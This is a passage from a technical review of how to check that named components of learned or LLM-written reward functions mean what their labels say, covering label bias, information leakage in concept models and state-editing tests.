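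*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reusable components called modules. A language model writes a name, a list of inputs and a description for each module, then writes code to match. The reward is a weighted sum of up to five modules. After each round of training, the language model adds, removes or revises modules based on how each module's reward changed.

One kind of revision can change a module's description and code but keeps its name to make tracking easier, so a module called "balance_reward" could end up measuring something else. The weights depend partly on the model's judgment and partly on how closely a module's reward rose and fell with the task score during training. Two modules whose rewards rise together get similar credit, even if only one of them helped.

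MLREF outperformed the better of two earlier systems, one of them Eureka, by an average of 25.2% in seven locomotion tasks and 6.6% in ten manipulation tasks, although it ranked first in only six of the 17. When Liu and colleagues removed the steps in which the model analyzes the task and the training results, average performance on three tasks fell to 53.3% of the full system's. These tests show that working with named modules can produce good rewards, but not whether the names fit the modules. The system itself checks only that the code runs and that the agent scores well.

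*TalkToAgent* splits an existing reward into named parts. It includes a language model that acts as an evaluator, but the evaluator's instructions cover only the alternative policies that the system generates, not the split of the reward. The system chose the right type of explanation for up to 97.5% of test questions, but the paper reports no error rate for the names. Naming is easy in the paper's example, which controls the water levels in a set of tanks, because the reward is already a sum of two errors in water level and a penalty for abrupt changes.

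*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how such code goes wrong in small grid worlds where an agent must find keys and open doors. One common fault was misunderstanding the environment, such as using the wrong number for an action, so that a term called "pick up key" could reward the agent for dropping the key. Another was a small reward that the agent could collect endlessly. In one case, an agent received 0.02 for every step forward and learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time.

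More detailed instructions helped. When the prompt listed every action and data field, all the reward functions that Wang and colleagues evaluated passed an automatic check for invalid actions and undocumented fields, although one model produced 29 rejected attempts along the way. But a component can still reward a valid action that doesn't match its name. For example, a component named "progress" would pass the check even if it rewarded every forward step. In all of these systems, someone has to read the code or test it on chosen situations to know whether a name is right.

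### When the labels are wrong

A component can fit its training labels perfectly and still have a misleading name if the labels are wrong. One common cause is the *halo effect*, in which a person's overall impression affects their judgment of specific qualities. Suppose two runs of the cup robot are equally fast, but one has a spill. If 60% of annotators call the clean run faster because they like it better, the speed head learns to score the run with the spill lower by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Leakage can begin this way, and a weighted sum would then count the spill twice.

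More comparisons would not correct this error. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for whether any set of scores can explain the answers exactly. The log-odds for $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$ must add up to zero, and so must the log-odds around every longer loop. This test detects some inconsistent judgments, but it does not detect a steady bias, such as a preference for concise answers, because the bias behaves just like part of the score.

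The best evidence on halo effects in component labels comes from language models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) had people rate models on seven attributes and found that the average ratings were strongly correlated across attributes. That alone doesn't prove a halo effect, since a better model may be better at everything. The ratings also contained information about specific attributes. After the shared part was removed, people who said an attribute mattered to them still gave relatively higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. When each stated priority was paired with the wrong attribute, the average effect was close to zero.

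Asking about separate qualities may reduce the halo effect. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people rank AI-generated images higher when the faces are more attractive. One reward model had comparatively little of this bias, and its annotators had described each image and rated its quality before ranking it. The researchers suggest that these earlier steps may have focused attention on image quality, and propose testing ratings on several dimensions.

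Replacing people with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding a sentence saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted a language model's judgments of it by 12 to 13 percentage points.

Axes can also overlap when every label is accurate. For the shorts, Torne and colleagues' ten axes include the quality of each of three folds, the wrinkles in each fold and the final alignment. One bad fold can lower several of these scores, so an equally weighted sum would penalize it several times. Overall judgments can't correct the weights if wrinkles and fold quality always change together in the same proportion, just as the total couldn't be used to separate the full cup from the heavy toolbox.

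The opposite problem is an axis that nobody named. In *PREDILECT*, one participant preferred a robot that "was less close to hitting a human/wall". The feature list in GPT-4's prompt had no entry for walls, so the model recorded only distance to people and speed. Letting annotators name their own axes makes such omissions less likely, but people still have to notice a quality before they can name it. As the shorts-folding robot improved, the labels shifted from whether it made each fold to how wrinkled and well aligned the folds were.

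A missing axis can also distort the relative weights of the others. Suppose the hurried cup robot also passed close to a child, and this accounts for 0.81 of the log-odds in favor of the careful run. The correct $\beta$ for speed is then (2.20 + 0.81 − 1.39)/2.94 = 0.55, twice the earlier estimate, which left out that axis and so understated how much people care about speed. If people consistently prefer one of two runs that tie on every named axis, an axis may be missing.

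## How the meaning of one component gets into another

*Leakage* is information in a component's output that its label does not account for, whether it comes from another component or from the task as a whole. For example, a spill head's name is not fully accurate if the head also responds to the weight of the robot's toolbox. Biased labels can cause leakage, but it can also happen when every label is accurate.

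Most research on leakage concerns *concept bottleneck models*, which classify images in two steps. One network predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has red wings, and another predicts the species from those concepts alone. Each concept corresponds to a reward component, and the species to the total reward. The comparison is inexact because the species network learns how to combine the concepts, while a labeled sum just adds its components.

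### Extra information, in bits

The definitions use *mutual information*, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. If $B$ is a fair coin flip and $A$ reveals the result, the mutual information is one bit.

Let $C_i$ be the true value of component $i$, $\hat C_i$ the head's output and $Y$ the overall outcome. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a definition for each source of leakage. In *inter-component leakage*, the output reveals more about another component than the true value does:

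$$I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j).$$

In *task leakage*, the output reveals more about the overall outcome than the true value does:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y).$$

Suppose the cup robot spills on half of its steps and carries a heavy toolbox on half of them, independently. A leaky spill head subtracts an extra 0.1 whenever the toolbox is heavy:

| Spill | Toolbox | True spill | Leaky spill head | True energy | Total |
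|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Light | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| No | Heavy | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Yes | Light | −4 | −4 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| Yes | Heavy | −4 | −4.1 | −0.3 | −4.3 |

The toolbox's weight can be determined exactly from the leaky output, whereas the true spill value gives no information about the toolbox, so there is one bit of inter-component leakage. There is also one bit of task leakage, because identifying the total takes two bits and the leaky output provides both, while the true spill value provides only one. The head would still pass an accuracy check, because counting outputs below −2 as spills classifies every case correctly.

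Task leakage can also occur by itself. Suppose people's overall judgments depend partly on how close the robot passes to a child, which no component covers. If the spill head's output drops slightly when a child is near, that output carries more information about those judgments but no more about energy.

A leak distorts an explanation only when it differs enough between actions to change a bar. The number of bits doesn't measure how much harm a leak does, because an extra 0.001 for the heavy toolbox would carry the same one bit as an extra 0.1.

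### What does not count as leakage

An output can count as leakage only if there is a true value to compare it with. When an engineer knows only the total, such as the −1.1 for a fast step, no split of that total counts as leakage, because nothing determines how much of it the spill head should have learned.

True components can also be correlated. If the robot hurries when it is late, it spills more and uses more energy, so even a perfect spill head's output helps predict energy use. The definitions allow for this by comparing the output with the true value. A value head can legitimately depend on more than a reward head does. For example, if a low battery makes the robot move slowly and spill less, an accurate spill value head must respond to the battery.

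Heads often share network layers, and a shared layer may contain information about the cup, the toolbox and the arm's speed. This is leakage only if a head's output includes information it should exclude.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn the definitions into scores. Their score for task leakage is

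$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat C_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The leaky spill head scores (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A similar score for inter-component leakage compares the outputs with each other. A head that is both leaky and inaccurate can score zero, because the information it lost about its own target offsets the information it gained.

One of their comparisons shows why accuracy is a poor test. Two models that classified pictures of simple 3D shapes were both 100% accurate on the concepts and the final class, and differed only in how much weight training gave to the concept labels. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts. The other did 67 percentage points worse, so it must have relied on something else in its outputs. The leakage scores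 correctly identified the worse model. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the task-leakage score and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a different measure,

$$I(Y;\hat C\,|\,C),$$

which is how much the outputs reveal about the outcome to someone who already knows all the true concepts. To find where leakage occurs, they build a decision tree from the true concepts and check which of its final groups a predicted probability can divide further. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the same quantity by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. In synthetic data with known leakage, their estimates mostly rose and fell as they should.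 They also depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

This measure is always zero when the total is exactly the sum of the true components, because the components then determine the total. This holds for every possible set of heads, including one with the leaky spill head in the table. The measure can detect leakage only if the outcome depends on something that no component covers, such as the distance to the child.

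Most measurements in this area come from image classifiers and synthetic data, some come from reward models for language models, and a few direct checks come from control tasks. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes agents that choose their actions using predicted concepts. Replacing every prediction with the true value at every step reduced their reward slightly, which suggests a small amount of leakage. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) tests a network that predicts what an agent will see. Setting its "moka pot" concept to zero made the pots fade from the predicted image, so the concept affects the prediction, but it could also carry other information.

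Those two checks concern concepts. The closest evidence for reward heads comes from RD2, where the treasure component was 0.25 lower when the agent hit only the monster than when nothing happened.

### Heads that cover for each other's errors

Suppose the true values are −4 for spill and −0.1 for energy, but the network outputs −3.7 and −0.4. The total is still −4.1, so a loss on the total doesn't correct either error. If this happens only when the cup is full, the energy output contains information about whether the cup is full. An engineer can look for errors with opposite signs, or correct one output and see whether the total gets worse. Here, changing the spill output to −4 moves the total from the correct −4.1 to −4.4.

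The remedy is a separate loss for each component, which requires separate labels. Designers often keep a loss on the overall outcome as well:

$$L=L_{\text{total}}+\lambda\sum_i L_i.$$

Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as they increased $\lambda$, the weight on the concept labels, but leveled off above zero. When $\lambda$ was about 10 or more, either the models learned the task poorly or leakage rose again.

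They also found that two conditions make leakage worse. When they removed some of the concepts the task required, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the final layer was linear but the task was not, it increased in seven of nine, and a high weight on the concept labels generally didn't make up for this. The second condition matters for labeled sums because addition is linear. If people mind a spill more when a child is nearby, a loss on the total will make the components encode that dependence, whatever their labels.

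An engineer can also block gradients so that the loss on the total doesn't change the heads. Training then doesn't push any head to compensate for another's errors, but the total is less accurate whenever the components leave something out.

### Things that always occur together

Separate labels determine the value of each component, but not which cue a head uses to predict it. If every full cup comes with a heavy toolbox, the spill head can match all its labels by using the toolbox as its cue. The mistake appears only when the robot carries a full cup with a light toolbox.

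Bird classifiers make similar mistakes. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) compared six concept models, five of which identified 95% or 96% of the concepts correctly in ordinary photographs. In synthetic images that gave birds an attribute they don't normally have, all six models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time. The models seem to have memorized which attributes go with each species.

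Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured the effect of co-occurrence on reward models for language models. They used responses with separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction following, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the other. The reward model learned only from comparisons based on this total. The researchers varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data, then tested the model on similar data and on data where the correlation was negative:

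| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy with negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Changing the test data lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points even when the ratings are uncorrelated in training, and by about 10 when their correlation is 0.9. Accuracy on similar data barely changes, so an ordinary test would miss most of the problem.

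The most direct remedy is to collect data on the missing combinations, but some of them, such as a robot moving fast near a child, are expensive or unsafe to produce on purpose.

Another remedy is to hide the toolbox from the spill head, which closes this route completely if no other input reveals the toolbox. But the designer has to know in advance which inputs matter. If a heavy toolbox makes the arm shake, it does cause spills, and a head without that input will miss them. Inputs are also hard to restrict when they all come from one camera.

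*Adversarial training* tries to remove the unwanted information from the network's features. A second network, the guesser, tries to work out the toolbox's weight from the features that the spill head uses. Training adjusts those features to minimize

$$L_{\text{reward}}-\lambda L_{\text{guess}},$$

so they must predict the spill labels well while making the guesser fail.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this method on a model with one head for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In the training data, people who judged helpfulness mostly saw ordinary requests, and people who judged harmlessness mostly saw prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The guesser predicted which of the two objectives a person was judging. The researchers then tested each head on the other kind of prompt. Separate heads did better than a single network that received the objective as an input, and adversarial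 training helped further, especially when few training examples paired an objective with the other kind of prompt. With no such examples, every model's accuracy was below 55%, close to chance.

Adversarial training can also remove information that a head needs. Suppose 90% of full cups come with a heavy toolbox and 90% of half-full cups come with a light one. Any features that show the cup's fullness let the guesser identify the toolbox 90% of the time. To reduce this to 50%, training would have to remove information about fullness from the features, and the spill head needs that information. Using separate guessers for full and half-full cups would avoid the conflict, but only if the data include both toolboxes with each kind of cup.

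### Labels colored by an overall impression

A leakage score that treats the speed labels as the truth will be zero if the speed head's output matches them exactly, even when a halo effect has biased the labels. To detect the bias, an engineer needs an independent record, such as each run's duration, and can check whether speed scores depend on spills among runs that took equally long.

In the full dataset that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used, the ratings for truthfulness and instruction following have a correlation of 0.63. As with the ratings of seven attributes, the correlation alone doesn't prove a halo effect.

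Separate losses and blocked gradients can't correct a label that is already biased. One possible remedy is to hide the irrelevant part of the video, so that people who judge speed can't see whether water left the cup. This takes extra work, and it fails when the quality is hard to judge out of context, as with carefulness, which may depend on almost everything in the scene.

A link between component scores and overall preferences can still be useful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a reward model for language models with several output heads on shared features. One head learned from plentiful overall preferences, and the others learned from scarcer ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Training on the attribute ratings made the overall score harder to exploit, and training on the preferences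 improved the attribute scores so much that a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed one with 70 billion. Blocking the gradient from the overall head would give up the improvement in attribute scores.

A theorem in the paper explains part of this result. If overall preferences and attribute ratings are positively related, then after training

$$\text{average attribute score}\;\ge\;c\times\text{overall score}-\varepsilon,$$

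where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The guarantee covers only the average of the attributes. If the cup robot becomes more careful and its speed score rises instead of its carefulness score, the average can still satisfy the theorem. So joint training can make component scores more useful for predicting quality without making their labels more faithful.

### Continuous outputs

A head that outputs any number between 0 and 1 can carry much more information than a yes or no. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using concepts chosen to be useless. They trained a network to answer "is this a 4?" and "is this a 5?" on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then predicted from those two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. Since the correct answer to both questions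 was always "no", the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

Joint training can't explain this result, because the researchers had finished training the concept network before they introduced the odd-or-even task, which is equivalent to blocking the gradient. They explain that a concept's probability depends on how far the image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it preserves some differences between images. The "is 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the concept outputs geometrically, as a projection of the input that keeps some of its structure.

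When training is joint, the outputs can carry much more information. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The concept labels covered only two of the numbers. A network that received the two true labels had an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the jointly trained concept model reached 0.999. Each of its two outputs could also predict the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. The final layer made one of the labeled concepts look more important than it was, presumably because its output also carried information about the missing concept. A reward component could gain misleading influence in the same way.

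A simple test for hidden signal is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this with images from ten classes, so accuracy without leakage should be 10%, because the shuffled labels contain no information about the image. The paper reports strong leakage in an earlier method whose final layer extracts class information from continuous concept scores.

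The obvious remedy is to round each output to 0 or 1. In the comparison by Alshami and colleagues, models with binary outputs had almost no leakage, but they were sometimes much less accurate:

| Dataset | Binary concepts | Continuous concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Object parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Object parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

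The gap in the middle row is large because PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. Even a classifier that receives the true concepts reaches only about 12% accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best that the true concepts allow. By that definition, about 60 percentage points of the continuous models' accuracy are leakage. On the bird data, where the concepts cover the task well, rounding barely lowers accuracy.

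Rounding outputs doesn't guarantee that they are free of leakage, because their errors can also carry information. If a binary spill head makes mistakes only when the toolbox is heavy, a mistake reveals that the toolbox is heavy. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless binary concepts captured more information about the images than expected.

Rounding works better for rewards based on events than for rewards based on amounts. A spill head could output 1 for a spill and 0 otherwise, and the program would multiply that output by −4. This would remove the extra 0.1 in the leaky head. Energy use is continuous, however, and value heads need fine distinctions because two actions may differ only slightly in value.

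Other remedies limit the information without rounding. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the goal as a *minimal* representation, one that contains only information about its target. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains with a penalty on excess information. The resulting models started with much higher accuracy than binary models and improved steadily as the researchers replaced more predicted concepts with true ones. A penalty with too much weight would also remove information about the target.

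Making the outputs uncorrelated does not stop one from carrying information about another, because correlation measures only linear relationships. A number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no correlation with its square, although it determines the square. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that makes the outputs uncorrelated and could still predict each concept from the representations of the others.

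### When leakage is useful

The PartImageNet results show the harm that banning leakage can do when the named concepts leave out much of what matters. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concepts are normally incomplete in this way and that some leakage is *benign*. To count as benign, the extra information must cover what the concepts miss, and the information about each named concept must stay in the part of the model that changes when a person corrects that concept.

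To test this idea, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabeled outputs. An extra loss penalized the model's mistakes when it received the true values of all the named concepts. The model classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model that used only the named concepts, and it identified the concepts about equally well. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five highest-weighted outputs, while two training runs of the model without unlabeled outputs shared 4.45. Without the extra loss, the overlap between the two models fell to 2.01, so adding unlabeled outputs was not enough by itself to keep the named concepts in use.

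*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) identifies a gap in the argument. It proves that correcting a concept can make the prediction worse by any amount, even when the conditions for benign leakage hold arbitrarily closely. It also finds that the extra loss helps when a person corrects every concept, but not reliably when the person corrects only some. The paper therefore adds a penalty for any correction that makes the prediction worse, which substantially reduced the problem. A labeled sum has the same weakness when its heads have offsetting errors. Correcting only the spill output moved the total from −4.1 to −4.4, while correcting both outputs would have left it unchanged.

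*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled task leakage when the concepts are incomplete, but treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable. For a labeled sum, this suggests giving the unexplained part its own component, called "other". An engineer can train the named heads on their own labels, block the total's gradient from reaching them, and train "other" on whatever they leave unexplained. If a total of −4.9 includes −4 for spill, −0.1 for energy and −0.8 for passing close to a child, a reward chart would show the −0.8 under "other" rather than "spill".

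The label "other" barely limits what the component can contain, and the component can grow too large. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may rely so heavily on unlabeled outputs that it effectively ignores the named ones. In the experiment with three numbers, Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabeled output to capture the missing concept, but the output didn't capture it consistently and sometimes contained information about the named concepts. An "other" component can also absorb the errors of the named heads. If the spill head predicts −3.7 instead of −4, "other" will learn the missing −0.3, and an engineer may look for an unnamed objective even though the −0.3 is part of the penalty for spilling water.

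## Testing a label by changing the state

A label is *faithful* if its component changes when the named thing changes and stays the same when only other things change. Ordinary runs rarely show whether a label is faithful, because things that occur together in training usually occur together in testing. An engineer can check a label by changing one part of the state at a time and watching the component.

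Removing a component, rather than changing the state, shows how the component affects the robot's behavior, much as the influence measure of MacGlashan and colleagues does for a single decision. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that learns to roll a patient over. The researchers removed each term of its reward in turn, retrained the robot, and ran the result 100 times on each of five body models. Without the force penalty, the robot earned more raw reward by using far more force. But this kind of test can't show whether a term's name is right. Suppose the cup robot's "spill" head really penalizes speed. Removing that head would make the robot move faster and spill more water, but so would removing a head that really penalized spills.

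### A table of heads and factors

The test has four steps:

1. Before looking at any output, write down how much each head should change when each factor changes.
2. Save a state and change one factor while keeping the others fixed.
3. Record the change in every head, including heads whose labels have nothing to do with the edit.
4. Compare the changes with the predictions, then repeat from other starting states.

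For the cup robot, the heads are delivery, spill and energy, and the factors are whether water leaves the cup, how fast the arm moves and whether the cup reaches the table. Water and speed are hard to separate because the robot normally spills only when it moves fast. But a lid lets it move fast without losing water, and an overfull cup loses water even at low speed. Assume that a fast step costs 0.2 more energy than a slow one. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Each cell gives the measured change, with the predicted change in parentheses:

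| Head | Water leaves the cup | Arm moves fast, not slowly | Cup reaches the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.0 (0) | −0.1 (0) | +9.8 (+10) |
| Spill | −0.4 (−4) | −3.5 (0) | 0.0 (0) |
| Energy | 0.0 (0) | −0.2 (−0.2) | 0.0 (0) |

The spill head mostly tracks speed. It would still look accurate on ordinary data. If the two changes add up, a fast step that spills water gets −3.9, close to the true −4, and a slow step without a spill gets about 0. The mistake matters when speed no longer predicts spills. With a lid on the cup, the robot would move slowly for no good reason, and a reward chart would label the penalty it was avoiding "spill". With an overfull cup, the robot would spill water even when moving slowly, with almost no penalty.

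Two numbers summarize each row. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the measured change in head $i$ when factor $j$ changes, let $P_{ij}$ be the predicted change, and let $n$ be the factor that the head's label names. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}_i=\frac{\Delta_{in}}{P_{in}},\qquad \text{specificity}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{in}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ij}|}.$$

Sensitivity is the fraction of the predicted change that occurs, and specificity is the share of the head's total response that comes from the named factor. Both are about 1 for delivery and energy. For spill, sensitivity is 0.4/4 = 0.10 and specificity is 0.4/3.9 = 0.10. The two can differ. A spill head that changes by −2 for water and does not respond to anything else has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 1. If it changes by −4 for water and −4 for speed, its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.5.

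A negative sensitivity means the head's output moves in the wrong direction. When a head has learned from comparisons, its scale is arbitrary, so only the sign of its sensitivity is meaningful. Its specificity is still usable because rescaling the head doesn't change it, but specificity depends on the size of the edits. A tiny change in speed would make the faulty spill head look good, so the edits should cover the range the robot will encounter in use.

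Research on language models has measured the two properties separately, on undivided rewards. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests sensitivity by making correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, with 100 pairs of each kind per dataset. It records the average change in reward and how often the reward moves in the right direction. *DynaCF* (2026) tests the other property. It rewrites the formatting, length or tone of a preferred answer while keeping the content, and computes

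$$\big|\,[R(\text{original})-R(\text{rejected})]-[R(\text{rewritten})-R(\text{rejected})]\,\big|,$$

which should be close to zero. When no valid rewrite is available, the method also sets its sensitivity score to zero, so an untested answer looks as good as a perfectly stable one. In a table of heads and factors, an untested cell should stay blank.

### Value heads need new rollouts

The rows above are for reward heads, which predict one step. If someone moves the table while the robot is still at its starting point, no water leaves the cup at that step, so the spill reward head's output should not change. But the robot will take a different route, and its future spills may change. A spill value head that responds to the table's position may therefore be accurate.

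Suppose the careful robot never spilled on its old route, but the new route has a sharp corner where it spills at the third step in half its runs. The correct spill value falls from 0 to 0.5 × (−3.24) = −1.62. A value head that did not respond to the table would look perfectly specific, but its estimate would be wrong.

The engineer can find the correct change by running the robot many times from both states. Let $\tilde s$ be the edited state and $\bar G_i$ the average discounted return of component $i$ over runs that begin with action $a$ and then follow the robot's fixed policy. The error of the value head is

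$$\big[\hat Q_i(\tilde s,a)-\hat Q_i(s,a)\big]-\big[\bar G_i(\tilde s,a)-\bar G_i(s,a)\big].$$

Each run past the corner returns either 0 or −3.24, so an average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.16. That is precise enough to reject a head that predicts no change, but not to distinguish −1.5 from −1.62.

These returns must come from a trusted measure of spilled water, such as the simulator's own record. If the engineer computes them with the reward head, a value head could match them perfectly even if both heads track speed instead of spilled water. The runs must also follow the policy whose returns the value head estimates. For an HRA head, that is the policy of an agent pursuing only that head's component.

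Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, draw the same distinction for learned robot rewards. If a robot loses something it had achieved, a measure of progress should fall, but the expected future reward can stay high if the robot will probably recover. For policy-dependent values, their benchmark therefore checks only the direction of the response.

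Splitting a value by time makes it easier to locate an error. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict the expected reward at each of the next few steps. If a spill head had the same form, the engineer could test its first prediction as they would a reward head, and compare each later prediction with the same step in the runs. After the table moves, the change should appear in the prediction for the third step.

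### What saliency maps leave open

Nobody seems to have published the full test on the labeled reward heads of a control agent. Researchers have more often relied on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

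Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind using Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games whose state a researcher can edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. People often say that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and the saliency map highlighted the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting changed in strength even though the tunnel was still there, so the agent had not learned to recognize tunnels wherever they were.

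Their second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The highlighting followed nearly the same pattern each time, but the agent's performance suffered to different degrees, so the map showed that the score mattered but not how. The third test measured whether the map highlighted enemies near the player more than distant ones, as it seemed to. There was almost no relationship between distance and highlighting, even when the researchers moved the enemies themselves.

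Lu and colleagues made saliency maps for separate reward components in Gopher, a game in which the player controls a farmer. Their agent had a value head and a reward head for each component, and the reward heads learned from the true component rewards. In a state where the farmer had just filled a hole, the map for the "ground" value highlighted the scoreboard. The map for the "ground" reward highlighted part of the ground and the farmer's body, though not very precisely. They think the value map confuses cause and effect, since the reward changes the score. They suggest that a value compresses so much of the future that it can distort the causes of individual rewards.

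That is plausible, but the map can't confirm it. The network might use the score to track time, for example, and time can be relevant to future reward. Changing only the digits and rerunning the game would show whether the response was justified. Lu and colleagues did alter the scoreboard to train R-Mask, their method for learning components from the total. They blended parts of each image with an image that had no score, and trained the network to represent both versions alike. But they did not use these edits to test the heads.

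They also measured fidelity, which is how often the agent would choose the same action if each component received only the inputs its mask lets through. In Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask scored 66%, while a version without the penalties for large or overlapping masks scored 88%. The second version's masks were dense and very similar to each other, so high fidelity doesn't show that the components have different meanings.

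Listing how much each part of a network adds to its output has a similar limitation. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines two reward models for language models. Each model's output is exactly the sum of contributions from 64 internal parts, plus small fixed terms. Nadaf compared each part's contribution with the effect of replacing its activity during a preferred answer with its activity during a rejected one. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one comparison of helpfulness, the last layer had the largest contribution (5.60), but replacing activity in the first layer had the largest effect (30.31).

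In Nadaf's comparison, late layers contributed a lot to the sum, but replacing them had almost no effect, presumably because other parts compensated. This is a reason not to read an exact sum as a list of causes, although Nadaf used only one pair of answers per quality and internal parts of a network are not labeled reward components.

### Editing the input of a learned reward

The closest thing to a label test in control is in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* by Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020). They trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. In each episode, the block is in one of two corners. The network's predictions closely matched the true reward, but a saliency map suggested that they didn't depend on where the goal had been before the agent moved. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network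 had instead learned the rule "output 0 if a goal is visible, and 1 otherwise".

They checked this with transitions that could not occur in the game:

| Edited transition | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Agent covers one goal, another is visible | 1 | About 0 |
| Agent covers one goal, many are visible | 1 | Negative |

The label "reached the goal" fit all the ordinary data but was false. In the original game, a goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it, so rewarding the agent for reaching the goal gives the same rewards as rewarding it when the goal disappears. The saliency map helped form the guess that the reward depends on the goal disappearing, and edits to the state confirmed it.

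Michaud and colleagues also trained reward networks on Atari games. In Seaquest, the displayed score changes in the same frame as the reward, and the network's map highlighted the score. In Breakout, the score changes one step later, and the network's map highlighted the ball. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became very noisy. Each network had a single output with no separate components, so these experiments tested only one row of the table and could not show whether one component had taken on another's meaning.

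Tools for making such edits are now common. *HackAtari* (2024) provides altered versions of Atari games that can expose shortcuts, such as a Pong agent that follows its opponent instead of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explains that the software changes values in the game's memory because the games' source code is not public. These studies test what an agent does, and recording every reward head's output during the same edits would take little extra work.

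### Objections to the test

Edited states may be impossible, and a network's response to an impossible image may be poor evidence of how it behaves in use. Atrey and colleagues raise this problem for saliency maps, many of which are made by blurring or masking pixels, which produces images the game could never display. Editing the game's state avoids part of the problem because the game then draws a coherent picture. The engineer can also favor edits that could happen in reality, such as putting a lid on the cup.

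Another option is to find real pairs that already differ in the right way. Liang and colleagues' benchmark contains 1,117 videos of real robots. Some pairs contrast an action that has its intended effect with one that doesn't, such as wiping with a rag and wiping with an empty gripper. Others contrast a correct destination with a wrong one, or a result that lasts with one the robot later undoes. Such cases are rare in ordinary recordings, so a random test set would contain few.

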